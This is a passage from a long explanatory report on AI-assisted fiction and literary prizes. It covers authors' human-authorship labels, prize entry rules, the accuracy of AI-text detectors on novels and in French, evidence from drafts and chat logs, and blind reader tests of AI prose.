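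Ganley (2026), the society's chief executive, apologised the next day in *CEO Blog* for failing to communicate the charter's purpose. She wrote that nobody could ever use generative AI in a "truly ethical" way, because of how companies trained the models, the damage to the environment and the harm to disempowered communities. She defended the charter as a way to get publishers to disclose what they now do with AI "in the shadows". The founders of the Prix Pascal, whom most of her members would regard as opponents, make nearly the same argument about writers.

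The society then used its *AI Charter feedback form* to ask members whether such a pledge had any value in principle, and gave removing "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change. On 21 October it withdrew from the charter. It said in Davis (2026), *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, that it wanted time to listen to members' views, and that a discussion would follow at its annual meeting on 19 November. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* linked the decision to the protests. The society didn't say that the charter was wrong, and it doesn't appear to have announced a replacement since.

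The Human Authored logo caused no comparable revolt, although it allows members to brainstorm with the models that Ganley says nobody can use ethically. The logo is meant to help authors sell books in a market full of AI-generated ones, whereas many members evidently thought the charter would help publishers who want to pay fewer authors.

### Entry rules at established prizes

An earlier compromise had failed in much the same way. In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, barred works written entirely by an AI model. Authors who had used one along the way remained eligible if they disclosed it, and voters would decide how much it mattered. Members protested, and within days the association apologised and barred any work that a model had written even in part. Nominees must still disclose whether they used a model at any point in the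 writing process, but any use now disqualifies them, so they have little reason to disclose it.

Some rules on AI also apply to a book's cover. The organisers of New Zealand's Ockham book awards changed their AI rules in August 2025, and that November they disqualified books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because the cover designs contained AI-generated material. Nobody had accused either author of using AI to write. Their publisher complained that the rule had come too late for anyone to change a cover. The Authors Guild also doesn't allow its certification mark on a book with AI cover art, even though the certification applies only to the text.

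The Pulitzer Prizes have had more success with disclosure. In 2024 the organisers for the first time required journalism entrants to declare any use of AI, and two of that year's winners had done so. One team had used machine learning to sort police misconduct files, and the other to find bomb craters in satellite images. This is encouraging for novelists who use AI for research, but it is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a paragraph of fiction declared as AI-written.

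All these rules predate the scandals of 2026. The clearest change since then is at the Goncourt, where the academy has begun to run its candidates through a detector and Claudel wants a written exclusion of AI. He will have to word it carefully, because a ban on any use of AI would have disqualified the academy's 2026 winner. The academy removed Orélien's novel for being "very largely" produced by AI, but a rule with that threshold would admit a novel with three AI-generated chapters out of thirty. A limit like the American one, which allows only a trifling amount of generated text, would fit both decisions better.

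The Commonwealth Foundation has not had to say publicly which uses of AI it would accept, because it concluded that Nazir had not used AI. Its decision would have been much harder if he had admitted to asking a chatbot about snakes.

Prizes such as the Booker complicate any rule on AI use because publishers submit the books. The publisher would have to vouch for how the author worked, as Boréal and Grasset did for Orélien in September.

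### One novelist under five rules

Suppose a novelist is writing about the Paris flood of 1910. She (a) asks an AI model how high the Seine rose, (b) has it correct her spelling, (c) asks it what might bring two estranged sisters back together, and then (d) has it redraft a chapter that isn't working. Alternatively, she (e) gives it an outline and has it draft the whole book.

Amazon requires self-publishing authors to tell it about text that an AI tool created, even if they edited it heavily afterwards. They don't have to mention AI if they wrote the text themselves and used a tool to refine it, or if they only got ideas from one.

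| Use of the model | British label | American label | Canadian label | Nebula Awards | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Historical research | Allowed | Not mentioned, probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear | No declaration |
| (b) Spelling | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | No declaration |
| (c) Plot suggestion | Allowed as brainstorming | Only at a very high level | Allowed | Probably disqualified | No declaration |
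| (d) One redrafted chapter | Almost certainly not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Disqualified | Possibly no declaration |
| (e) Whole draft | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Disqualified | Declaration required |

The Nebula rule is unclear on research and spelling because it depends on what counts as the writing process. Search engines and word processors now have language models built in, so an author could break a strict version of the rule without noticing.

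Plot suggestions cause the most trouble for the Authors Guild. The whole second half of a novel may depend on the answer to a seemingly harmless question about two sisters, if the model proposes that one has been hiding the other's letters for twenty years. The author might also dislike all ten of the model's suggestions and think of an eleventh out of annoyance, and it's hard to see how anyone could write a rule for that.

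The organisations disagree about the redrafted chapter. She wrote it and a model improved it, so on Amazon she could reasonably describe it as AI-assisted and declare nothing, but the Authors Guild would refuse to certify the book. If she then rewrites the model's version by hand until only a tenth of its words remain, a ten-page chapter contains about one page of generated text, or a third of one per cent of a 300-page novel. That may or may not count as trifling. The Guild follows the US Copyright Office's guidance on this and gives no percentage in its answers to authors.

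Under the Society of Authors' charter, an author's publisher would expect her to mention a chapter redrafted by AI if it was "material", but she could honestly think that one chapter in thirty wasn't. The Prix Pascal's organisers would welcome a book with one redrafted chapter or one drafted entirely by AI, as long as she described her method in the technical file. A book that a model had only spell-checked would hardly count as co-written.

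### What an unchecked promise is worth

None of the three writers' organisations tests the books. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable way to do so, but it does verify authors' identities, limit how many new titles each can register in a year, and charge non-members $10 a title. These measures should stop scammers from certifying AI-generated books in bulk, but not an established novelist who used AI to redraft one chapter.

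The Guild points out that publishers also rely on unverified promises, such as the guarantees in a book contract, and that nobody calls those an honour system, because an author who lies is legally liable. But publishers have found this year that they can learn little from such guarantees. A guarantee is most useful once somebody has proof, and proof of AI use is rare.

Still, an author who lies to get the American mark breaks a licence agreement, infringes a trademark and perhaps defrauds her readers. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, describes a clause that lets the Guild make her tell distributors and customers that the book didn't qualify, which would hurt a novelist with a reputation more than most fines.

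How much the declaration helps readers depends on how many people it deters. Suppose 100 novelists want the logo and ten of them used a model to write part of their book. If the declaration deters five of those ten, five of the 95 books that carry the logo shouldn't, which is one in nineteen instead of one in ten. That is an improvement, but a reader who takes the logo as proof will still sometimes be wrong.

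Writer Beware calls honour-system certifications "deceptive by their very nature" because it thinks many readers will take a seal on a cover as proof, and few will know that it rests on the author's word. John Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, defends it in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Book (and Bird) Room. He says his own declaration is a promise to the reader and is "not about proof". Nearly a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the Canadian launch, which he takes as a sign that writers are willing to make that promise.

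Degen's defence is reasonable, but the words on the logo don't match it. "Human Authored" reads as a fact that somebody has confirmed. "The author declares that no AI wrote this text" would be clumsier but more honest, and it would also make clear that the label doesn't cover research or plot.

Some companies have tried to offer more than a promise. Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through the detector Pangram and issues a seal for a "human score" of 95 or above, for up to $90 plus $10 for the certificates, according to Writer Beware. The seal's value depends entirely on the detector's accuracy. Authortegrity planned to combine a detector with identity checks and early drafts, but it defined a human-authored book as one in which a person had created at least half of the content, so a model could have written 150 pages of a 300-page novel. The service has been on hold since at least January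 2026. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* advertises a certificate that works through publishers as well as authors, and has Margaret Atwood's endorsement. Involving publishers seems sensible, because editors see a book at several stages and could notice if a chapter suddenly changed style.

The writers' organisations could strengthen their own promise without a detector by requiring authors to keep dated drafts and show them to an independent reader if someone made a serious accusation. A dishonest author would then have to forge months of work. Some members would hate the idea. Degen has years of drafts of his own crime novel but says he has no interest in taking part in what he calls the "prove you're human" sweepstakes.

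## Whether anyone can tell that a novel was written with AI

A ban on AI writing works only if juries and publishers can detect it without relying on the writer's word. If they can't, the ban catches only careless writers, and the founders of the Prix Pascal have the better argument. The organisers raised the question before entries opened, in a 3 September post on the Prix Pascal blog titled "Can a literary critic recognise a text written by an AI?"

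The best detectors now identify nearly all English fiction that a model writes from a simple prompt, and they rarely flag fiction written by people. They are much less reliable on other languages, translations, and pages that a person and a model both worked on, which are the kinds of writing a French jury is most likely to argue about.

A ban can deter people even when detection is imperfect, just as speed cameras slow drivers down although most speeding goes unpunished. A novelist with a career to lose may decide that even a 50 per cent chance of being caught is too high. But a ban works only if honest writers are safe from false accusations, since someone who might be accused anyway has less to gain from obeying the rule.

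### What a detector measures

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes three methods. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A model writes by picking likely continuations, so its prose is usually easier for another model to predict than a person's. After "she opened the shutters and looked down at the", most models would give "street" a high probability and "accordion" a low one. Other detectors make small changes to a text and check whether each altered version is less probable than the original. A model's wording tends to be close to the most probable version, so almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to human prose have more mixed effects.

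Pangram uses the third method, a trained classifier. Its makers collect large numbers of texts that they know to be human or AI-generated, and adjust a neural network until it separates the two. The cues it uses come from this training, not from a list of suspicious words, and may include sentence rhythm, favourite phrases or the way paragraphs end. Because the result comes without reasons, an accused author can't easily dispute it.

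A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human texts wrongly flagged as AI) but more misses (AI texts that go unflagged). Pangram tuned version 3.1 of its detector to make a false positive one-fifth as likely as a miss.

A novel is far longer than the texts in most detector tests. Pangram divides anything over 400 words into shorter passages, judges each one and combines the results, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). At 400 words each, a 50,000-word manuscript would make 125 passages. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human passages, a novel written without AI would have one or two flagged passages on average. At 0.1 per cent, about one human novel in eight would have at least one. False flags like these may explain the "few ridiculous dregs" that Claudel mentioned in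 other Goncourt candidates, though a little real AI use would produce the same result.

AI use can also be harder to detect in long texts, and a short novel has about 50,000 words. Pangram says that its model before version 3.3 sometimes labelled AI-generated texts of more than 2,000 words as a mix of human and AI writing, because it mistook passages near the end for human writing. The company says the newer version makes this mistake much less often.

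### Error rates on fiction

A much-cited 2023 study of 14 detectors found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator. People who dismiss all detectors are often still thinking of results from that period.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human texts. About half were excerpts from English novels published before 2000, averaging 967 words. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart with similar content for each text. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made no mistakes on the novels. The free detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, wrongly flagged 53 per cent of the human excerpts.

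Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on text from newer models. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022, from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages on similar subjects, once from a basic prompt and once from a prompt with five samples of an author's work and an instruction to imitate the style.

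| Test and detector | Human fiction wrongly flagged | AI fiction missed | AI fiction missed when imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: Pangram | 0% | 0% | No test |
| Jabarian and Imas: GPTZero | 0.45% | 0 to 3.2%, depending on the model | No test |
| Jabarian and Imas: Originality.ai | 0.25% | 0 to 0.6%, depending on the model | No test |
| Epoch AI: Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
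| Epoch AI: GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 |
| Epoch AI: Originality.ai | 16 of 165 | 1 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

The first three rows are a best case, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold on the same texts they then scored. To get such good results from Originality.ai on novels, they had to count any text scoring above 0.0032 as AI-written. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector missed 37 per cent of Claude Opus 4's texts across all genres.

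Neither test that found zero errors is large enough to confirm the 0.0041 per cent error rate that Orélien's accusers also relied on. A detector that makes no mistakes on 165 human passages could still have a true error rate of almost 2 per cent, and Epoch AI's test used five passages from each author, which makes its result less certain. Even with no mistakes on 1,000 excerpts, the true rate could be 0.3 per cent. The best support for a figure as low as the accusers' comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), in which Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or about 0.01 per cent. That rate may not apply to novels.

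Two other tests from autumn 2026 show how much AI text goes undetected. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 87 per cent of narrative prose by leading models, with its false positive rate held to 0.1 per cent. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 per cent of texts in which a model had supplied both the ideas and the prose, and flagged no fully human ones. When a model supplied the ideas and a person wrote the prose, Pangram identified the prose as human 96 per cent of the time, so a novelist who gets her plot from a chatbot and writes it up herself will nearly always pass.

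Pangram has a commercial interest in results like these, and researchers who study AI writing aren't always independent of the company. Requarth points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four Pangram employees co-wrote a study of AI use in American newspapers that relied on Pangram's detector. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflict of interest, and their results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's, so the low error rates on English fiction are probably real.

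### French, translation and mixed pages

No large test appears to cover contemporary French novels, so a jury could only guess whether the English figures apply to them. The study of web pages included a test of Pangram 4 on AI-generated texts in languages other than English, and the detector caught 71 per cent of them. It may do better than that average in French, since its makers can train it on far more web text in French than in, say, Estonian.

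The tests of AI detectors on French text are small. Legouge (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, found that Pangram and GPTZero often spotted fully generated text but disagreed about text that a person had written with a model. Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor at Paris Nanterre, tried Pangram on texts whose history he knew. He had GPT translate a scientific abstract from 2015 into French, and the result scored 50 per cent AI. When he removed four subheadings without changing the sentences, the score fell to 32 per cent. The score for an English text by a model fell from 89 per cent to 65 or 79 per cent when he reordered its paragraphs. A French article from 2024 that openly presented a text by ChatGPT scored 93 per cent human as a whole.

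Las Vergnas chose these examples to support an argument, and says they don't measure an error rate. They do show that a detector's percentage doesn't measure how many words a model wrote. He also found that an unchanged sentence could change category when the text around it changed, which is a problem for a jury that wants to know which chapters of a novel came from a model.

If a model wrote three of a novel's thirty chapters, a perfect detector would flag a tenth of the passages and call the book mainly human, so the jury would have to look at the individual passages rather than the overall verdict. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was very low when only "AI" verdicts counted as AI use, and much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. A jury looking for three generated chapters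 would have to rely on "mixed" verdicts, which are more often wrong.

Translation causes a different problem, because testing only a foreign edition mostly tests the translator's work. Las Vergnas notes that Pangram's documentation excludes AI translations from what the detector is meant to judge. If a novelist writes in Portuguese and has a model translate the book into French, a high score may be right about the French wording but misleading about who imagined the story. If a human translates an AI-generated novel into French, a detector may well classify it as human-written.

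### Editing, imitation and plot

Light editing seems to do little to hide AI text from detectors. Las Vergnas changed the syntax, punctuation and sentence length of three scientific abstracts written by a model, and Pangram still classified them as entirely AI. Commercial "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to make it look human, work better against some detectors than others. In Jabarian and Imas's test, one humaniser made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI texts in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Imitation made AI text much harder to detect in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25 of 99 passages in Epoch AI's test, but hardly any harder in fiction.

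Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen texts, is a much bigger threat to detection. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which it cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. Fine-tuning takes more skill and effort than typing a prompt, so a jury that used a detector to enforce a ban would mostly catch amateurs.

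Russell, Rajendhran and their colleagues looked for signs of AI writing that remain when the style changes. They took 10,272 human short stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. This gave them 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words. A language model then answered questions about each one, such as how often it jumps in time, how openly the narrator states the theme, and whether the hero's choices bring about the ending. The AI stories contained more explanation of their themes and had tidier single plots.

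A classifier that used only these answers, with no information about style, scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. It did about as well on AI stories that had been edited for style. An ordinary trained classifier that used the actual words scored 99.9, but it had been trained on stories by the same five models. Binoculars, a detector based on predictability that had no such training, scored 55.9.

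A score of 93.2 still implies several mistakes per hundred stories, which is too many to support an accusation. The method could provide a second opinion on a book whose use of AI seems well disguised, but the researchers tested stories that models wrote alone. If an entrant planned an intricate plot herself and left only the sentences to a model, the method might classify her novel as human-written.

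### Readers who know the machine's habits

Most readers can't recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites experiments with 4,600 people who were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In another experiment, which used the older model GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, though they felt quite sure of their answers. The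 majority verdict of five people who often used models for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, which matched the detector Pangram and beat every other detector in the test.

This was harder than the paper's title suggests. After finding one gifted reader, the researchers recruited ten more people who used models frequently and had a background in writing or editing, but only four passed the entrance tests. Even these five readers were unreliable individually. One wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human articles in one batch as AI. Another caught none of the AI articles in the last batch, for which the model had been told to avoid known giveaways, because this reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer.

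The experts relied most on vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53 per cent of their explanations, and then on sentence patterns such as lists of exactly three things. More than 60 per cent of GPT-4o's articles included somebody called Emily or Sarah. Clues like these go out of date, and the models tested are about two years old. Strange writing is not a very reliable clue either. One expert took adventurous words such as "chunky" and "musky" as signs of a human food writer, while another thought a machine must have written that wheat "stores" a lineage. Readers had the same trouble with the benches in Nazir's story, and the inquiry later cleared him.

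The researchers tried a small pilot with stories from Reddit, but many of the human ones were recognizable by their capital letters and text-message spelling, which a publisher would have removed. A novel gives readers more material than an article, so a habit that seems natural on page 10 may seem mechanical by page 200. But a novelist also has more time to remove such habits.

If these results carry over to French fiction, jurors who avoid AI on principle would struggle to recognise AI writing. In October, the Prix Pascal's organisers said on their home page that the jury would include people with first-hand knowledge of AI tools. Such readers might be more useful to the Académie Goncourt than to the Prix Pascal, whose entrants declare their AI use anyway.

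### Files, drafts and chat logs

A book's working files can contain evidence of how it developed that the finished text can't. A word-processing document often records how long it was open for editing, as well as its creation date. Online editors also keep a version history, which can show whether a chapter grew over three weeks or appeared complete within a second.

Text may appear in a file all at once because a novelist wrote it by hand, dictated it or moved chapters between programs, so this pattern doesn't prove that AI was used. A gradual history doesn't prove that a person composed the text, because someone can copy out a model's chapter at normal typing speed. Dates can also mislead, since copying a file may give it a new one. Traces of an AI tool, like the markers in Orélien's documents, don't show what the tool did.

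Drafts are more informative if they show the author changing her mind. A character who disappears after the second draft, or a scene that moves from chapter 2 to chapter 9, is hard to explain unless somebody was working on the book. Models can now write convincing false drafts, so the date of a draft matters. An email to an editor with the chapter attached is better evidence than a file on the author's computer, because the editor has a copy.

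Chat logs are the most direct evidence of AI use. If a paragraph first appears in a chatbot's reply and later in the novel, the chatbot almost certainly wrote it. Logs can also show that a model supplied a plot or an ending, which no prose detector can do. But the author normally controls the logs and can delete them or show only some. Las Vergnas, who wrote an article with ChatGPT, published the main conversation behind it and accepts that such records are always partial.

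AI companies could make detection easier by watermarking their models' text. The model slightly favours certain words according to a hidden pattern, and anyone who has the key can check for it. Rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and a watermark wouldn't show who had the ideas. The EU's AI Act provides for machine-readable marking of generated content, within technical limits, but a jury can't assume that a human wrote any text without a mark.

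### How many of the accused would be innocent

Casaux also objected to how Orélien's accusers interpreted their percentage. A false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, not the chance that a flagged author is innocent, which also depends on how many entrants used AI.

Even a detector that wrongly flags few human novels can accuse a substantial share of authors falsely. In a hypothetical example, a prize that bans AI receives 500 novels, 25 of them written by a model. The detector catches 95 per cent of the AI novels and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. It therefore flags about 24 AI novels and 5 human ones, so about one in six accused authors is innocent. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the human novels, about one in fifty would be innocent.

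The share of accusations that are false rises as cheating becomes rarer. If only 5 of the 500 novels were AI-generated and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 5 AI-generated novels and 5 human-written ones. A ban that scared off most cheats would therefore make each remaining accusation less likely to be correct.

If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written novels, a list of 16 such novels, the same length as the Goncourt's first selection, has a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation in a year. At 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent, or about once in 60 years. The dispute over whether juries should use detectors depends heavily on this error rate, which nobody has properly measured for literary French.

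The Académie Goncourt could cheaply get a rough idea of how often Pangram mistakes human-written French novels for AI writing. When Pangram flagged a surprisingly high number of the papers submitted in 2026 to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the organisers also ran it on papers that a similar conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The academy could do the same with the novels on its own lists from 2010 to 2019. About 150 novels wouldn't be enough to confirm an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but they would be enough to show whether the detector regularly misclassified French literary prose.

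If the jury in the first example asked every flagged author for drafts before deciding, it would have to question 29 people. Most of the five innocent authors could probably produce convincing drafts.

### The opposite problem at the Prix Pascal

Nothing obvious stops someone from entering the Prix Pascal with a novel or memoir they wrote without AI. They might want the publication on offer, expect weak competition, or enjoy embarrassing the jury. Something similar happened in photography in 2024, when Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of an international competition. The jury gave it third place and it won the public vote, but the organisers disqualified it after he told them he had taken it with a camera.

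Detectors would be even less help here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 people enter, 475 with books a model wrote and 25 with books they wrote alone. With a 1 per cent error rate on human texts, the same detector would probably label all 25 human books correctly. It would also mislabel 5 per cent of the AI books, or about 24, as human. If the organisers rejected every book labelled human, nearly half of the rejected entrants would have followed the rules. At the 71 per cent detection rate for languages other than English, the organisers would reject about 138 entrants who had followed the rules along with the 25 who had not. The rejected books would also include many whose authors had worked hardest to remove the model's mannerisms, an effort a literary jury would presumably want to reward.

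The finished text alone cannot support either claim. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who get identical wording from a model, one after accepting its argument without thinking and the other after developing the argument in a long dialogue. The same could happen with a page of a novel, and then no detector, however good, could tell the two authors apart.

To prove that a model wrote part of a book, an accuser would need something like a chatbot log that contains the passage before it appears in the manuscript, or a credible confession. High detector scores on many passages can show that AI use is very likely, especially if expert readers agree and the author's drafts are missing. Proving that no model contributed anything is much harder, because dated drafts can show that a person wrote most of the sentences but not that the person never consulted a chatbot.

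The Prix Pascal's organisers have the easier task, because they need evidence that a writer used AI rather than evidence that they didn't. They could ask the ten finalists for complete, dated chat logs and a few intermediate drafts. Most people who worked with a model for weeks will already have these, while someone who wrote the book alone would have to fabricate weeks of chat logs.

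## Whether fiction written with AI is good enough to win prizes

Stories written with AI have already won prizes, but most of them were short, and in the most famous winner the model wrote only about a page. The Prix Pascal asks for 150 pages. Researchers have run careful blind tests on single pages, and the results depend heavily on how the model is set up. There is much less evidence about whole books.

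### The claim to be first

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award has accepted work by non-humans since it began in 2013. Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs it, requires only that an artificial intelligence have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. For the third edition, years before ChatGPT, a team led by the computer scientist Hitoshi Matsubara entered two stories. One passed the first round, where the judges didn't know its origin, according to Electric Literature's *Will the Next J.K. Rowling Be a Robot?*. The researchers chose the plot, took words and phrases from a human novel, and had a program assemble them into sentences. Matsubara estimated that humans did about 80 per cent of the work. Electric Literature reports four computer-written entries that year, while Dentsu, an advertising company that published a conversation with Matsubara, reports eleven.

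Anyone can enter the Hoshi award, but the AI Noberisuto Literary Prize is specifically for AI writing. It started in Japan in 2022, for short pieces and poems that people had written with a story-writing tool of the same name, according to Shabelnyk (2026) in *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing*. The winners never give their real names or appear in public, and Shabelnyk argues that the prize promotes the tool over the author. According to Yu, the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran a contest in 2024 for stories by people, machines or both, and required all entrants to document their process. That requirement is a precedent for the Prix Pascal's technical file.

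The founders' claim to be the first literary prize is therefore wrong for AI-assisted writing in general, but it may be right for books. These earlier competitions were for short work, and there seems to be no older prize reserved for book-length manuscripts written with AI.

The Hoshi award's organisers announced on 30 November 2026, in Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026), that the current edition, with 2,725 entries, would be the last. They say the award has largely achieved its aims, and they don't blame AI. Other Japanese competitions are struggling with the number of entries, though. The publisher Hayakawa received 1,012 entries for its science fiction contest this year instead of the usual 400 or so, according to Kim (2026), in *"AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*. Someone at the publisher guessed that at least two or three in ten entrants had used AI.

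### How much the machine wrote in earlier winners

| Work and prize | The model's share | What the judges knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen Yang, *The Land of Machine Memories*: second prize, Jiangsu science fiction contest, 2023 | Nearly all the text | Not told, but at least one recognised it | Shen planned to publish his method |
| Rie Kudan, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*: Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page in 143 | She described it in her acceptance speech | Kept the prize |
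| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*: AlphaPolis fantasy award, 2025 | A large majority | Unclear | Publisher cancelled the book and the manga |
| Shamizui, *Genome Tower*: Hoshi grand prize, 2026 | Apparently one invented name | AI allowed, entrants anonymous | Kept the prize |

Shen, a journalism professor in Beijing, used 66 prompts over three hours to generate a draft of more than 40,000 characters and submitted nearly 6,000 of them, according to Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?*. The organiser, who had invited him and didn't tell the judges how the story was written, called this "a bit like an experiment" in China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024). The judges had mixed opinions of the story's quality, and at least one easily recognised the prose as AI-written, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024).

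The prize was less impressive than the headlines suggested, because the contest was mainly for beginners and 90 of the nearly 200 entries won something, including 20 that received a special or first prize. So by 2023, a model could produce a story as good as decent amateur work if someone kept only a seventh of what it wrote.

Kudan won Japan's most prestigious award for new writers with a novel that one judge called "almost flawless" (Taipei Times, 2024). In her acceptance speech, she said that probably about 5 per cent of the text came directly from generative AI (The Japan Times, 2024). She later put the figure at one page in 143, or 0.7 per cent. She also said she had used the generated text only for a chatbot's replies in the story, and had modified it, according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*. Using AI for a chatbot's lines is sensible, but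 it isn't evidence that a model can write a prize-winning novel.

The AlphaPolis winner is much closer to what the Prix Pascal invites. The web novel, which its author says was mostly AI-generated, won both the grand prize and the readers' prize. Zotomayor reports in *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* that in November 2025 the publisher changed its rules to exclude such works and dropped its plans for a printed edition, though its site still lists the novel as a winner. The novel is an *isekai*, a genre in which an ordinary person ends up in a fantasy world. The genre's readers know its conventions well and many want to meet them again, whereas the Prix Pascal's organisers want a form that nobody expected.

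The 2026 Hoshi results are weak evidence that AI helps people win, though at first they look like the best available. The number of entries that the organisers counted as partly AI-created rose from 93 to 491 in a year, or 23 per cent of the total, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, according to Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026). If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, three or more of the four winners would come from that 23 per cent only about one year in 24. But one of the three, *Genome Tower*, owes almost nothing to AI. Without it there are two AI-assisted winners, and at least two would occur by chance about one year in four. The evidence also comes only from short stories, of at most 10,000 Japanese characters.

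Nazir's Commonwealth win, over 7,806 rivals, doesn't belong in lists of prizes won by fiction written with AI, though it often appears in them. The New Statesman (2026) called the win a possible "grim milestone" for literature, but an inquiry cleared him.

France has had openly AI-made books for some years. In 2023 the historian Raphaël Doan published *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté*, which imagines a Roman Empire that survives and has an industrial revolution. Doan used a language model to generate text and an image generator to make the pictures, and added historical commentary. The Prix Pascal now encourages this sort of non-fiction experiment, although Doan couldn't have entered his book because it had a traditional publisher.

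### Blind tests on a single page

The Prix Pascal manifesto's complaint that nobody knows the state of AI literature is out of date for short passages. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected 10,920 blind judgements for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

The researchers paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. The 50 authors imitated included Annie Ernaux, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

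Readers saw two unlabeled passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 British and American graduates recruited online.

| Readers choosing the AI passage (odds ratio in brackets) | Experts | General readers |
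|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | about 27% (0.13) | about 57% (1.82) |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer in style, prompted model | about 29% (0.16) | about 51% (1.06) |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. They compare the odds of picking the AI passage with the odds of picking the human one, and in a choice between two passages that squares the difference. A ratio of 5.42 therefore means that general readers picked the AI passage 70 per cent of the time, or a little over twice as often as the human one. (The percentages for the prompted models are worked out from the ratios in the same way.)

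Experts clearly preferred writing by people to writing by prompted models, but after fine-tuning they preferred the models' writing. Much of the change seems to come from removing clichés and other habits that trained readers dislike. General readers minded those habits far less, and slightly preferred the AI prose even before fine-tuning. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

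A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), looks at the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers praised text that flowed and was easy to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. In interviews with 21 of the writers, many who learned that they had picked the AI-written passage said they no longer trusted their own taste.

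The choice of jury therefore matters a great deal. General readers barely agreed with one another on quality: their agreement was about 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement among experts was 0.41 on prompted text and 0.67 on fine-tuned text. A jury of critics and publishers, like the one the Prix Pascal promised, should be harder on ordinary chatbot prose than a readers' vote.

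Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, which nearly any entrant could afford. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison understates the cost of a book written with AI, because the $81 covers only raw text that someone still has to plan, assemble and edit into a book.

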